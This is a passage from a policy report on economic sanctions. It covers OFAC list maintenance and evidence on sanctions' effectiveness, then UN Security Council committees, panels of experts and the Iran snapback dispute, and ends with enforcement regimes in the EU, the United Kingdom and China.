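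Treasury has started removing such entries. The 76 it removed in May 2026 included 39 dead people, 14 ships that no longer operate and 13 defunct companies, according to Reuters' *US removing 76 names from sanctions blacklist*. It removed 84 more in July and another 125 on 5 October, more than half of them Colombian, according to OlarteMoure's *Estrategia de la OFAC para modernizar sanciones financieras* (2026). The three rounds removed 285 entries, or less than 2 percent of the July total. In the week before the October round, OFAC had added 56 people and entities over alleged links to two criminal groups, Steptoe reports. The clean-up will help banks, but the list will probably keep growing unless OFAC also ends whole programmes, as it did with Syria in 2025.

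### Sanctions without an achievable aim

A short list would not help if the sanctions on it had no prospect of working. Drezner, a political scientist, argues that many policymakers now treat the damage sanctions cause as success in itself. Jack Lew had tried to rule this out as Treasury Secretary. In *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions* (March 2016), he said that sanctions exist to change future behaviour, and that governments should impose them only when reasonably confident that they will achieve their goal.

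The best-known attempt to measure how often sanctions work is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg. Its 2007 edition covers 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000 and counts 34 percent as at least partly successful. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when they sought a modest policy change, but only about a fifth of the time when they were meant to stop a military venture.

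Both scores depend on judgement. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 episodes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had decided 18 of the others. Sanctions often coincide with threats of war, negotiations or a fall in export prices, so careful researchers can differ widely on how much credit sanctions deserve.

Counting only imposed sanctions can also understate how often governments succeed, because it leaves out threats that worked. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, 40 give in at once, and 15 of the other 60 give in after it imposes sanctions. A dataset of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 25 percent, although the government got its way in 55 of 100 disputes. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which covers 1945 to 2005, includes threats for this reason. But governments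 choose whom to threaten, and may pick countries that were likely to give in anyway. The larger Global Sanctions Data Base measures success against governments' stated aims, largely using official statements, and governments have reasons to exaggerate their successes.

Officials can use these figures to compare kinds of cases, but not to predict whether a new sanction will work. GAO reviewed statistical studies in 2019 and found the best evidence for two conditions: sanctions worked better when an international organisation imposed them, and when the target already depended on the United States.

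Treasury can fairly object that much of its work does not seek concessions. Nobody expects a cartel's money launderer to negotiate, but listing him may still make it more expensive to move drug money. Burke also told the House hearing that the prospect of sanctions can change behaviour before anyone imposes them. Disruption is a legitimate aim, but officials would still have to measure it, for example by tracking the fees launderers charge, or they could count any sanction that hurt someone as a success.

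### Pushing business away from the dollar

Lew also warned that overusing sanctions could weaken them. He argued that the more the United States requires users of the dollar to follow its foreign policy, the greater the risk that business will move to other currencies. He wanted to reserve secondary sanctions for severe threats where there was international consensus and ordinary sanctions had fallen short. The concern is bipartisan. The 2021 review quotes Steven Mnuchin, Treasury Secretary in President Trump's first term, urging officials to consider the long-term effect on the dollar.

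However, a company that stops using the dollar needs another currency. The European Union imposes sanctions too, and China restricts money leaving the country. Lew himself thought no existing alternative was well placed to take over the dollar's role.

The dollar's share of central banks' reported currency reserves worldwide fell slowly, from about 71 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in September 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. Much of the money went into smaller currencies, such as the Canadian and Australian dollars, whose governments often join American sanctions. Exchange rates also distort the figures, and the Fund attributed almost all of a fall in the second quarter of 2025 to the weaker dollar. In late 2025, the dollar accounted for around half of the value of payments sent over SWIFT, and the yuan for about 3 percent.

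These totals can miss the change that matters most for sanctions. The reserve figures exclude gold, and central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes each year from 2022 to 2024. SWIFT's figures exclude payments that travel only over Chinese or Russian networks. Russian officials say their country now settles more than 90 percent of its trade with China in roubles and yuan. If that is roughly right, OFAC can no longer see a large flow of payments that it would like to stop, though the dollar remains dominant elsewhere. Sanctions are not the only cause of the shift, but in Russia's case they are clearly the main one.

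### Targets that damage legitimacy

Foreign banks and governments cooperate with Treasury partly because they believe that the people it sanctions have done something wrong. In 2024 the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. *How Trump's Treasury is shifting sanctions to punish his critics* (Eisner and Benincasa, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors between February and December 2025. It had previously sanctioned only two people at the court, both in 2020.

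Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the International Criminal Court, and the administration denies that the court has authority over their citizens. The legal dispute is serious, and a government may reasonably want to protect its soldiers and allies from a court it never accepted. But a supplier of missile parts can get off the sanctions list by stopping sales, while a judge might have to rule differently. A sanction with that condition puts pressure on the court's independence, whoever is right about its jurisdiction.

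Treasury also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge leading the case against former President Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of President Trump. It used a programme meant for serious human rights abuse and accused him of censorship and arbitrary detentions. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway in September 2025. Treasury then sanctioned the judge's wife, and in December the United States lifted the sanctions on both of them, although the conviction stood.

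Some removals raise the same doubt. The Biden administration sanctioned Antal Rogán, a Hungarian minister, for corruption in January 2025, and the Trump administration removed him from the list three months later. David Pressman, the American ambassador to Hungary when Rogán was sanctioned, said that Rogán's removal had nothing to do with changed behaviour. Pressman is not a neutral judge, because he served the administration that imposed the sanction. Treasury declined to comment when Eisner and Benincasa asked.

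It is harder to show that these cases have reduced cooperation with Treasury. In October 2025, eight months after the first new sanctions on the court, the United Kingdom joined the United States in acting against Prince Group. Allies evidently still help when they share the aim and can check the evidence, but they may be slower when it is secret and they have to trust Treasury.

### Bessent's case for aggressive sanctions

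Bessent agrees that old sanctions can outlive their purpose, but he still favors using sanctions forcefully. In a speech in New York in March 2025, he said the administration would use them "explicitly and aggressively", for immediate effect, and would monitor whether they met specific objectives. In Paris in May 2026, he said the best sanctions are "aggressive and targeted, with defined timelines", while those left in place for years without results can harm a population for generations (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*). He cited the easing of sanctions on Syria and Venezuela.

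The Russian case gives this argument some support, because mild sanctions after 2014 left Russia eight years to prepare. The administration also blocked Rosneft and Lukoil, a step its predecessor had avoided for fear of raising oil prices. By one measure it has also been more selective, since OFAC added about 1,300 names to its sanctions lists in 2025, down from over 3,000 in 2024. But the 2025 total was still well above the 880 added in 2017, and much of the earlier peak was due to the war in Ukraine.

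A sanctions shock works only if the target expects it to last. In March 2026 the administration temporarily lifted sanctions on Russian oil because the war with Iran had disrupted energy markets. Democrats at the April hearing said the administration had also let Iran earn billions from oil during the fighting. Keeping fuel affordable is a good reason for a waiver, but Moscow and Tehran will have noticed that a high oil price can get sanctions relaxed. Officials therefore have to account for the effect on fuel prices before they begin an aggressive sanctions policy.

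### Six questions for a sanctions programme

The 2021 test would be more useful if officials had to write down answers that someone could check later, and could not impose a sanction without them. In an emergency, they could freeze the assets first and answer within 90 days. The table applies six such questions to Operation Economic Outcast, the campaign against Iran that began in August 2026.

| Question | What a good answer contains | The Iran campaign |
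|---|---|---|
| Aim | A change in conduct that outsiders can observe | Reopening the Strait of Hormuz is easy to observe; a "lasting peace" is not |
| Theory of pressure | Who will lose what, and how that could change the decision | Iran's government gets less of its export money, but the naval blockade has the same effect |
| Cost | Who else will pay, and how much is acceptable | Iranian families lose remittances, and China could retaliate if OFAC punishes a large bank |
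| Allied support | Which governments will act | The UAE has restricted Iranian banking; China remains the main gap |
| Exit condition | What the target must do, and what relief follows | The June memorandum promised an end to sanctions, but a larger campaign followed |
| Review date | A day when the measures end unless evidence supports renewal | Treasury promised deadlines for other countries' compliance, which do not limit the campaign itself |

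The campaign does best on its aim, at least for the strait, and worst on its exit condition. The United States also left the nuclear agreement in 2018, so Iran's leaders have reason to doubt that a concession would bring sanctions relief. Treasury could reduce that doubt by stating how much shipping must pass through the strait for it to restore particular licences, perhaps starting with those for remittances.

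The sanctions on Iranian oil that began in 2012 were better justified, because their aim was narrow and the main buyers took part. The United States pressed importers to cut their purchases every six months, which spared China, Japan and South Korea a sudden shortage and let officials check progress regularly. Lew credits the sanctions with a 60 percent fall in Iran's oil exports and with helping to bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement. He was defending his own administration's policy, however, and Iran's election of a new president in 2013 also helped produce the agreement.

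A review date for sanctions needs a measurable target as well. Emergencies under IEEPA already lapse each year unless the President renews them. The Ethiopia programme ended this way in September 2026, but presidents have renewed the original Iran emergency every year since 1979.

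## Enforcing through the UN Security Council

An American president can renew sanctions alone, whereas the UN Security Council needs nine votes from its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and Russia) can veto the decision. But UN sanctions bind every country, including those whose banks do little business in New York.

### From a resolution to a frozen account

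The Council starts by adopting a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it order states to act against a threat to peace. The resolution sets out what states must forbid, such as selling arms to the target, and the grounds for freezing someone's assets. The current sanctions on North Korea began with Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted in 2006 after the country's first nuclear test.

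The Council creates a committee of all 15 of its members for each set of sanctions. Any UN member state can propose a name for the list. The committee decides by consensus, often in writing, and the name goes on the list if no member objects within five working days. A member that wants more time can place a hold. In the North Korea committee, a hold should normally last no more than six months, plus up to three in extraordinary circumstances, according to the *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. Other members can add holds. Under UN (2023) guidelines for the Haiti committee, a proposal stays pending until one of the members holding it objects or all of them lift their holds.

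The Council's sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any one of the ten elected members can block a name from being added to a sanctions list. An elected member cannot on its own stop the Council from adding the same name by resolution, but a permanent member can block the name in both the committee and the Council.

Each state then has to freeze the person's assets under its own law, because the UN has no banks or customs officers. States must also report back on what they have done (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A state that does nothing faces no set penalty, though the committee can write to it and investigators can name it in a report. The Council could also sanction officials or companies there, but a permanent member can veto that to protect itself or an ally.

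### How a panel of experts works

A panel of experts is a group of independent investigators who report on violations to a sanctions committee. The Council created the North Korea panel in 2009 and enlarged it from seven members to eight in 2013. The UN Secretary-General appointed the experts, who worked under the committee's direction, and the Council renewed their mandate every year. The UN pays for such panels from its regular budget, which the General Assembly approves.

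Panel experts can ask governments, banks and shipping companies for records, but they cannot force anyone to answer, and they need a government's permission to visit its country. An OFAC investigator, by contrast, can subpoena a New York bank. The North Korea panel had to work largely from satellite images, shipping data, company registers and whatever governments chose to share. UN guidance tells panels to rely on authenticated documents and, where possible, on what the experts have seen themselves, which is hard when a government shares a conclusion but keeps the intelligence behind it secret.

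In its last report, from March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. It also documented violations by Russia. The panel noted that Russia had stopped releasing its official trade data in April 2022, which made its trade with North Korea harder to measure (Kenyon 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*).

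### Russia's veto

On 28 March 2024 the Council voted on an American draft resolution to extend the panel for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. According to the UN record of the meeting, the Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years.

Russia's representative accused the panel of publishing biased information and relying on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. He also objected that the sanctions on North Korea had no end date. Russia had asked for all of them to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. China agreed that sanctions should not last indefinitely. The draft's supporters had offered some concessions, such as keeping the panel's midterm report confidential, but would not accept an expiry date for the sanctions.

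The complaint about evidence had some basis, since investigators who cannot enter a country depend on photographs. But Russia's main condition concerned the sanctions and would not have improved the panel's methods, so the complaint does not explain the veto. Russia also had a more direct reason to want the panel gone. Weeks earlier, the experts had said they were investigating reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea, according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

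The panel closed on 30 April 2024. The sanctions remained in force because repealing them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

### The replacement outside the UN

In October 2024, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work without a UN mandate. The members are the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

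| | UN panel, 2009–2024 | MSMT, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Eight experts, including Chinese and Russian ones | Eleven governments, all friendly to the United States |
| Evidence | Open sources, the experts' own enquiries, and information from any government willing to share it | Open sources and information from the 11 governments |
| Reports | Two a year | Three by September 2026, each on one topic |
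| Standing | A mandate from the Security Council | An agreement among its members |
| How it could end | The Council fails to renew it | Its members stop taking part |

The MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), concerns North Koreans who work abroad and hand over 80 to 90 percent of their wages to their government. In 2017 the Council barred all countries from letting North Koreans earn income within their borders and required them to send such workers home by 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 still work in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some make military drones in Russian factories.

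The top of that range is almost three times the bottom, so the team evidently knows much more about whether the practice exists than about how many workers are involved. Press coverage can hide this uncertainty, as when The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave the figure as around 100,000. The team warned 35 countries before publishing, and it printed replies that contained new, substantive information. This gave governments a chance to correct mistakes or quietly send workers home.

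Unlike the old panel, the team is not subject to a Russian veto, and its members may share intelligence with each other more freely than with a panel that included a Russian expert. Its reports have also led to sanctions. In October 2026, the team's members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). In a post reproduced in Enikos' *Βόρεια Κορέα*, a Greek news report, Japan's foreign ministry said these sanctions built on the team's reporting.

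But the team has less authority than the UN panel had. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that some Council members appear to feel the team's findings carry less weight, and suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining how it works. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), the 11 governments also urged the Council to restore the panel with the same strength and structure. An African government that hosts North Korean workers could dismiss a report by Washington's friends more easily than one that a Chinese expert had helped to write.

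Neither body could solve the main problem, which is that nearly all the workers are in China and Russia. Both countries voted for the ban in 2017, but either can veto any penalty for ignoring it.

### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

The Council's power to list people also met resistance in the courts. In October 2001 it listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets by copying the UN list into its own law. Nobody had told him the evidence against him, and no court could review the UN's decision.

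In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi. The judges held that EU law must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, and that Kadi had been unable to defend himself. They did not claim authority over the Security Council. The EU gave him a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2013 and required the EU to produce enough evidence to support at least one of the reasons for a listing.

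European governments could now break EU law by obeying the Council. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information from governments, talks to the listed person and reports to the committee. Until 2011, a single committee member could keep a person on the list indefinitely by refusing to agree to removal. Since then, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case.

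The Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, which had just over 250 of the more than 1,000 names on the UN's lists in April 2023, according to UN (2023). People on other lists apply to an office called the Focal Point, which then mainly passed requests on to governments and the committee. It had received requests involving 96 individuals and 39 entities, and committees had removed 17 of each, about a quarter of the total. The Council strengthened the Focal Point's role in 2024. The removal rate alone does not show whether the process is fair, because nobody outside the committees can tell how many of the others deserved removal.

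The Kadi cases matter to any international body that wants banks to freeze money, because courts in the banks' countries can undo a freeze if the body cannot explain its decision.

### The disputed return of the Iran sanctions

When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, the Council lifted most of its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, so the resolution included a "snapback" mechanism. A party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one government could bring the sanctions back even if the other 14 members objected.

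France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the mechanism in August 2025. They say six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September (the evening of the 27th in New York). Among other measures, the resolutions require states to freeze certain Iranian assets and stop arms deals with Iran.

Russia and China reject the snapback as invalid. They also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's role in the matter. The second argument holds only if the first does, because the resolution was to end the Council's consideration of Iran only if nobody had activated snapback (Security Council Report, 2026). Russia and China also complained that there had been no consensus, but Global Sanctions' *UN Security Council debates UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) points out that snapback does not require one. The Europeans seem to have the better reading of the text, but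 no court has the job of settling the dispute, and governments act on whichever reading they prefer.

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, so they blocked the bodies that were supposed to run them. The sanctions committee had not met a year after its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In April 2026 the UN proposed eight experts for the panel, and Russia and China rejected them all, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). They could do this because the Council appoints a panel's members by consensus (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). On 17 September they vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which 11 Council members supported, and the panel ended without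 ever having had any members.

The quarrel has also affected other sanctions. The Council allocates its committee chairs as a package, and by August 2026 it still had not agreed on the chairs for that year. Russia and China were only partly to blame. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the United States had apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee because of tensions between the two presidents. Some work continued without chairs. In February, the Council's president forwarded the al-Qaida monitoring team's report in place of the committee's chair.

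Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said the United States would form a monitoring group for Iran outside the UN and invite others to join, but he did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. In November the G7 countries said they would keep implementing the restored sanctions, Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries call on Iran to resume cooperation with IAEA* reported. In practice, the sanctions now apply only where governments recognize them, and China, Iran's most important customer, does not.

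### How often UN sanctions have worked

The fullest study of the results of UN targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, who had worked on the Interlaken manual. They divided the UN's targeted sanctions since 1991 into about sixty episodes, starting a new one when the Council substantially changed the measures or their purpose. They judged each episode separately on three aims: coercing the target to change its behaviour, constraining what it could do, and signalling that it had broken an international norm. An episode counted as effective on an aim only if the UN came close to achieving it and the sanctions contributed significantly.

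By that test, UN sanctions coerced their targets about 10 percent of the time, and constrained them or sent an effective signal a little more than a quarter of the time. Like the success rates in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, these figures rest on the researchers' judgement. The UN's sanctions also nearly always came alongside mediation, peacekeeping or national sanctions. And because the UN tends to act on conflicts that others have already failed to settle, a low success rate does not prove that its sanctions are weak.

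North Korea shows why the aims should be judged separately. The sanctions plainly failed to coerce it, since the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated in April 2026 that it had "a few dozen" warheads. They may still have constrained it, because a government that could trade freely might have built more.

### Rules that survive a hostile member

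How much one hostile government can block depends on the voting rules. The IAEA's board decides by majority, and in September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, over the objections of China, Russia and Niger. A consensus rule would have prevented the referral. However, the IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, and the Security Council could not even appoint a committee chair.

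Consensus makes states more likely to carry out decisions, because they have accepted them. Powerful governments may also refuse to join a body that can outvote them, which would leave their banks outside its reach. A reasonable compromise would be to decide facts and appointments by majority and keep a stricter voting rule for penalties. A government could then still block a penalty, but only after independent investigators had published their findings.

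Automatic penalties get around the veto, but only for the steps they cover. Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions automatic but left the committee and panel dependent on agreement among governments that were certain to disagree. A treaty body that copied snapback would also need a standing staff, a chair who stays in office until there is a successor, and money already set aside.

A single government could trigger automatic rules on weak evidence or for political reasons. Requiring an independent finding first would reduce that risk. It would also address part of the Russian and Chinese complaint about Iran, because the government that makes the accusation can now also trigger the penalty.

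One permanent member can end a renewable mandate by vetoing its renewal. The North Korea panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, while the sanctions stayed in force until the Council voted to end them. A permanent member that disliked both could therefore end the panel but not the sanctions, which left rules in force with nobody at the UN to investigate violations. The Council could have avoided this by giving the panel a mandate for as long as the sanctions lasted. Under Russia's proposed expiry date, the sanctions would have needed renewal too, so Russia could have ended them a year later with one more veto.

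## Sanctions enforcement in the EU, the United Kingdom and China

A UN asset freeze has no effect until governments order banks to carry it out. The EU, the United Kingdom and China each have laws for this. All three also impose sanctions without Security Council approval, and each divides the work of enforcement differently.

| Task | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Council of the EU, unanimously | Foreign Office, or the Treasury under one counter-terrorism regime | Foreign Ministry, Commerce Ministry and other departments |
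| Gathering evidence | Member states and the EU's diplomatic service | The same two departments, with police and intelligence agencies | The ministries, which publish little of it |
| Granting licences | National authorities | Treasury for finance, a separate office for trade | Mainly the Commerce Ministry |
| Punishing breaches | National regulators and prosecutors | Treasury for civil fines, police and prosecutors for crimes | Ministries, and courts in damages suits |
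| Reviewing a listing | EU courts | High Court | No court, under the main sanctions law |
| Main leverage | The euro, SWIFT, the single market | London's banks and insurers | Rare earths, factories, Chinese customers |

### One EU list and 27 enforcers

Ministers from the 27 member states add names to the EU's list through the Council of the EU, and any one of them can veto a listing. The Russia sanctions lapse unless the Council renews them every six months, so each government has regular chances to demand concessions. In March 2025 the Council dropped four people, including the businessman Moshe Kantor, after Hungary threatened to block the renewal of a list of more than 2,000 names.

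In December 2025 the EU used an emergency economic power in its treaties to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets frozen indefinitely. That power requires only a qualified majority, so Hungary and Slovakia could not veto the decision. It would probably be hard to justify using the same power to add an individual arms dealer to the sanctions list, because one dealer does not threaten Europe's economy.

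The EU has no equivalent of OIA. National intelligence agencies are reluctant to release secrets that the Council might have to show a court, so the Council relies heavily on press articles and company websites for evidence. EU judges also examine the evidence more closely than American judges usually do. In April 2024 they annulled early listings of the Russian bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven because the Council had not substantiated its reasons. But their assets stayed frozen because the Council had since renewed the listings, and the men had to challenge each renewal separately.

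Each EU member state issues its own licences and punishes violations itself. A French bank applies to the French Treasury for a licence, while a German bank applies to the Bundesbank. A company may therefore find it easier to break the rules in a country that rarely prosecutes.

A 2024 directive is meant to narrow these differences by making serious breaches a crime in every country it binds. The penalties include up to five years in prison and company fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million, according to National Law Review's *Lost in Transposition* (2025). Countries had until 20 May 2025 to put the directive into national law. That July the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 that had not fully done so. *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (O'Kane, 2026) counted nine cases still open in June 2026, although four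 of those countries had passed laws by then. Enforcing these laws also takes prosecutors who understand trade finance and have time for such cases.

Some officials want an EU body to enforce sanctions. In 2022 Mairead McGuinness, then the EU's financial services commissioner, suggested a European version of OFAC, and the French and German justice ministers proposed letting the European Public Prosecutor's Office handle sanctions cases. That office now prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, and national leaders would have to agree unanimously to extend its powers. A central prosecutor could stop companies from exploiting the member states with the weakest enforcement, but it would not help the Council agree on whom to sanction or obtain better evidence for its listings.

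### Britain's sanctions office

The United Kingdom set up the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) inside its Treasury in 2016. OFSI had a few dozen staff before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and more than 100 by late 2023. The Foreign Office chooses most targets, while OFSI licenses exceptions and fines banks.

In its 2024–25 review, OFSI reported £37 billion in frozen assets, including £22.5 billion under the Russia sanctions and £13 billion under the Libya sanctions. It made 904 licensing decisions, granting 471 licences and refusing 35. Applicants withdrew most of the other applications.

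OFSI fines few companies. Excluding terrorism cases, it closed 214 cases of suspected breaches that year, of which 23 ended in warning letters and two in fines. It closed 76 of the others without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The two fines totalled £480,000, most of it from the Moscow office of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, which had paid £3.9 million to sanctioned people while hurriedly closing down. Another 240 cases were still open in April 2025, so the small number of fines partly reflects how long investigations take.

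The UK Parliament made fines for sanctions breaches easier to impose by introducing strict civil liability, which took effect on 15 June 2022. Before then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) had to show that a company knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules.

OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) explains a £4.7 million fine on Citibank's London branch for making 970 prohibited payments worth £19.7 million, mostly in 2022. OFSI did not count another 106 payments as breaches, because they predated strict liability and a Citi company outside the United Kingdom had added the sanctioned Russian bank to the payment chain.

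Many of the failures were ordinary. Citibank's software did not match "PAO Sovcomflot", the name in the bank's own records, with "Sovcomflot" on the sanctions list, because it did not allow for the Russian company prefix "PAO". In other cases, the system screened a payment before adding the sanctioned correspondent bank to it. A backlog of alerts also left some accounts open for weeks. Even if the state publishes an accurate name within minutes, enforcement still depends on software settings that officials have never seen.

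The law allowed a maximum fine of 50 percent of the value of the payments, or about £9.9 million. OFSI evidently started from 40 percent of that value, or £7.9 million. It took 20 percent off this starting figure because the bank had disclosed most of the breaches and cooperated, and another 20 percent for settling, as Duane Morris' *UK* describes, which left £4.7 million. The fine, which Duane Morris calls OFSI's second-largest, came more than four years after many of the payments.

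### The 2026 changes to British penalties

OFSI changed its penalty rules on 9 February 2026 to speed up cases. A company can now get up to 30 percent off its penalty for disclosing a breach and cooperating, up to 20 percent for giving a full early account of what happened, and 20 percent for settling within 30 business days. OFSI can also use a short procedure for lesser offences, such as a first failure to answer its questions, with fines usually between £5,000 and £10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions Regimes* (2026).

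Many respondents to OFSI's consultation objected that companies would now report less, because the old discount for reporting a serious breach had been as high as 50 percent. OFSI (2026) replied that larger discounts would weaken deterrence, and that a company could still reduce its penalty by 70 percent by combining all three discounts. The objection deserves some weight because more than half of the suspected breaches recorded in 2024–25 came from self-reports. A small firm may also be unable to afford the internal investigation that the early-account discount requires.

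On 31 August the Chancellor, John Healey, announced that the maximum fine would double to 100 percent of the value of a breach. Parliament still has to change the law, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions Tracker* (2026). If the maximum had already doubled and OFSI had started from the same share of it, Citibank's fine would have been about £9.5 million.

Enforcement is weaker for goods. A separate trade office received 178 reports of possible breaches in 2025–26 but took no enforcement action of its own. It referred 40 cases to the customs authority because they predated the office's powers. Mondaq's *Trade Sanctions Developments* (2026) adds that the office's intelligence staff started only 6 percent of new cases, while more than 60 percent of the reports came from financial firms required to file them.

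### One company under three ownership tests

Suppose the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have all listed a Russian steel trader. He owns 49 percent of a pipe company in Dubai. An independent investor paid a fair price for the other 51 percent but lets the trader choose the directors and approve every large contract. Customers in New York, Frankfurt and London each owe the company $1 million.

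The New York customer can probably pay, because OFAC's rule counts only ownership and a 49 percent stake is too small to trigger it. The customer is still barred from dealing with the trader himself.

The London customer needs a licence to pay, because British law also covers companies that a listed person controls. Control exists if it is reasonable to expect that the person could direct the company's affairs if he chose to, and the trader already directs them.

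EU guidance also treats the company as controlled, so the Frankfurt customer must start by assuming that the money would benefit the trader. But the customer may pay if it can reasonably show that the trader will not use or benefit from the money. Paying into a locked account that pays only the company's staff might be enough, but an ordinary payment into the company's account would not be.

The tests also differ on ownership. In the second and third rows below, no listed owner controls the company and the owners do not act together.

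| Listed owners of the company | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 49% and control | Not blocked automatically | Presumed frozen | Frozen |
| One, with exactly 50% | Blocked | Presumed frozen | Not frozen |
| Two, with 30% each | Blocked | Presumed frozen | Not frozen |

The British test covers someone who reduces their stake to 49 percent but keeps running the business, but it is much harder to apply. In 2023 the Court of Appeal remarked that the test, read literally, could mean that President Putin controls every company in Russia. Another judge narrowed that interpretation within weeks. Citibank also struggled to assess companies quickly enough. In May 2022, overwhelmed by alerts, it told staff to request a restriction on an account under investigation only if they had evidence that a listed person owned at least 50 percent of the company. OFSI found that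 this made accounts more likely to stay open.

In February 2026 the UK government asked businesses how its ownership and control tests were working. It is considering a threshold of "50% or more" and adding up the stakes of several sanctioned owners, as the United States and the EU do, but it intends to keep the control test largely as it is. It accepts that the difficulty of applying that test may have led to de-risking. The ownership changes would let banks that work in all three places use one calculation and save their lawyers' time for questions of control.

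### Europe's law against obeying American sanctions

The EU has also tried to protect its companies from American sanctions. Its blocking statute of 1996 forbids them to comply with certain American laws, originally aimed mainly at trade with Cuba, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. When President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the statute. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the American laws could ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

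In November 2018 Deutsche Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States, cut off phone and internet service to Bank Melli's Hamburg branch. Bank Melli sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but may have to prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it was obeying American law. National courts must also consider how much the company would lose by continuing the contract.

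The statute therefore gave Bank Melli an argument in court, but it did not make Iranian customers attractive. SWIFT, based in Belgium, suspended several Iranian banks the same month, although EU governments opposed the American sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then founded Instex, a company to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money through the usual banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. These governments had enough staff and legal power, but they could not compensate a company for losing its American business.

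### China's countermeasures

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets ministries act against people who help to make or carry out foreign measures against the country. Ministries can freeze their property in China, refuse them visas and ban dealings with them. These decisions are final, so a target cannot challenge them in court as it could challenge EU sanctions. Implementing rules of March 2025 list the property that officials can freeze, including bank deposits, shares and intellectual property, and set penalties for Chinese organisations that fail to carry out the ministries' decisions.

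The Commerce Ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it can bar from trade and investment in China. Its 2021 blocking rules let it forbid people in China to obey a foreign sanction. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations against foreign legal action that has effects in China and against some kinds of information gathering about Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

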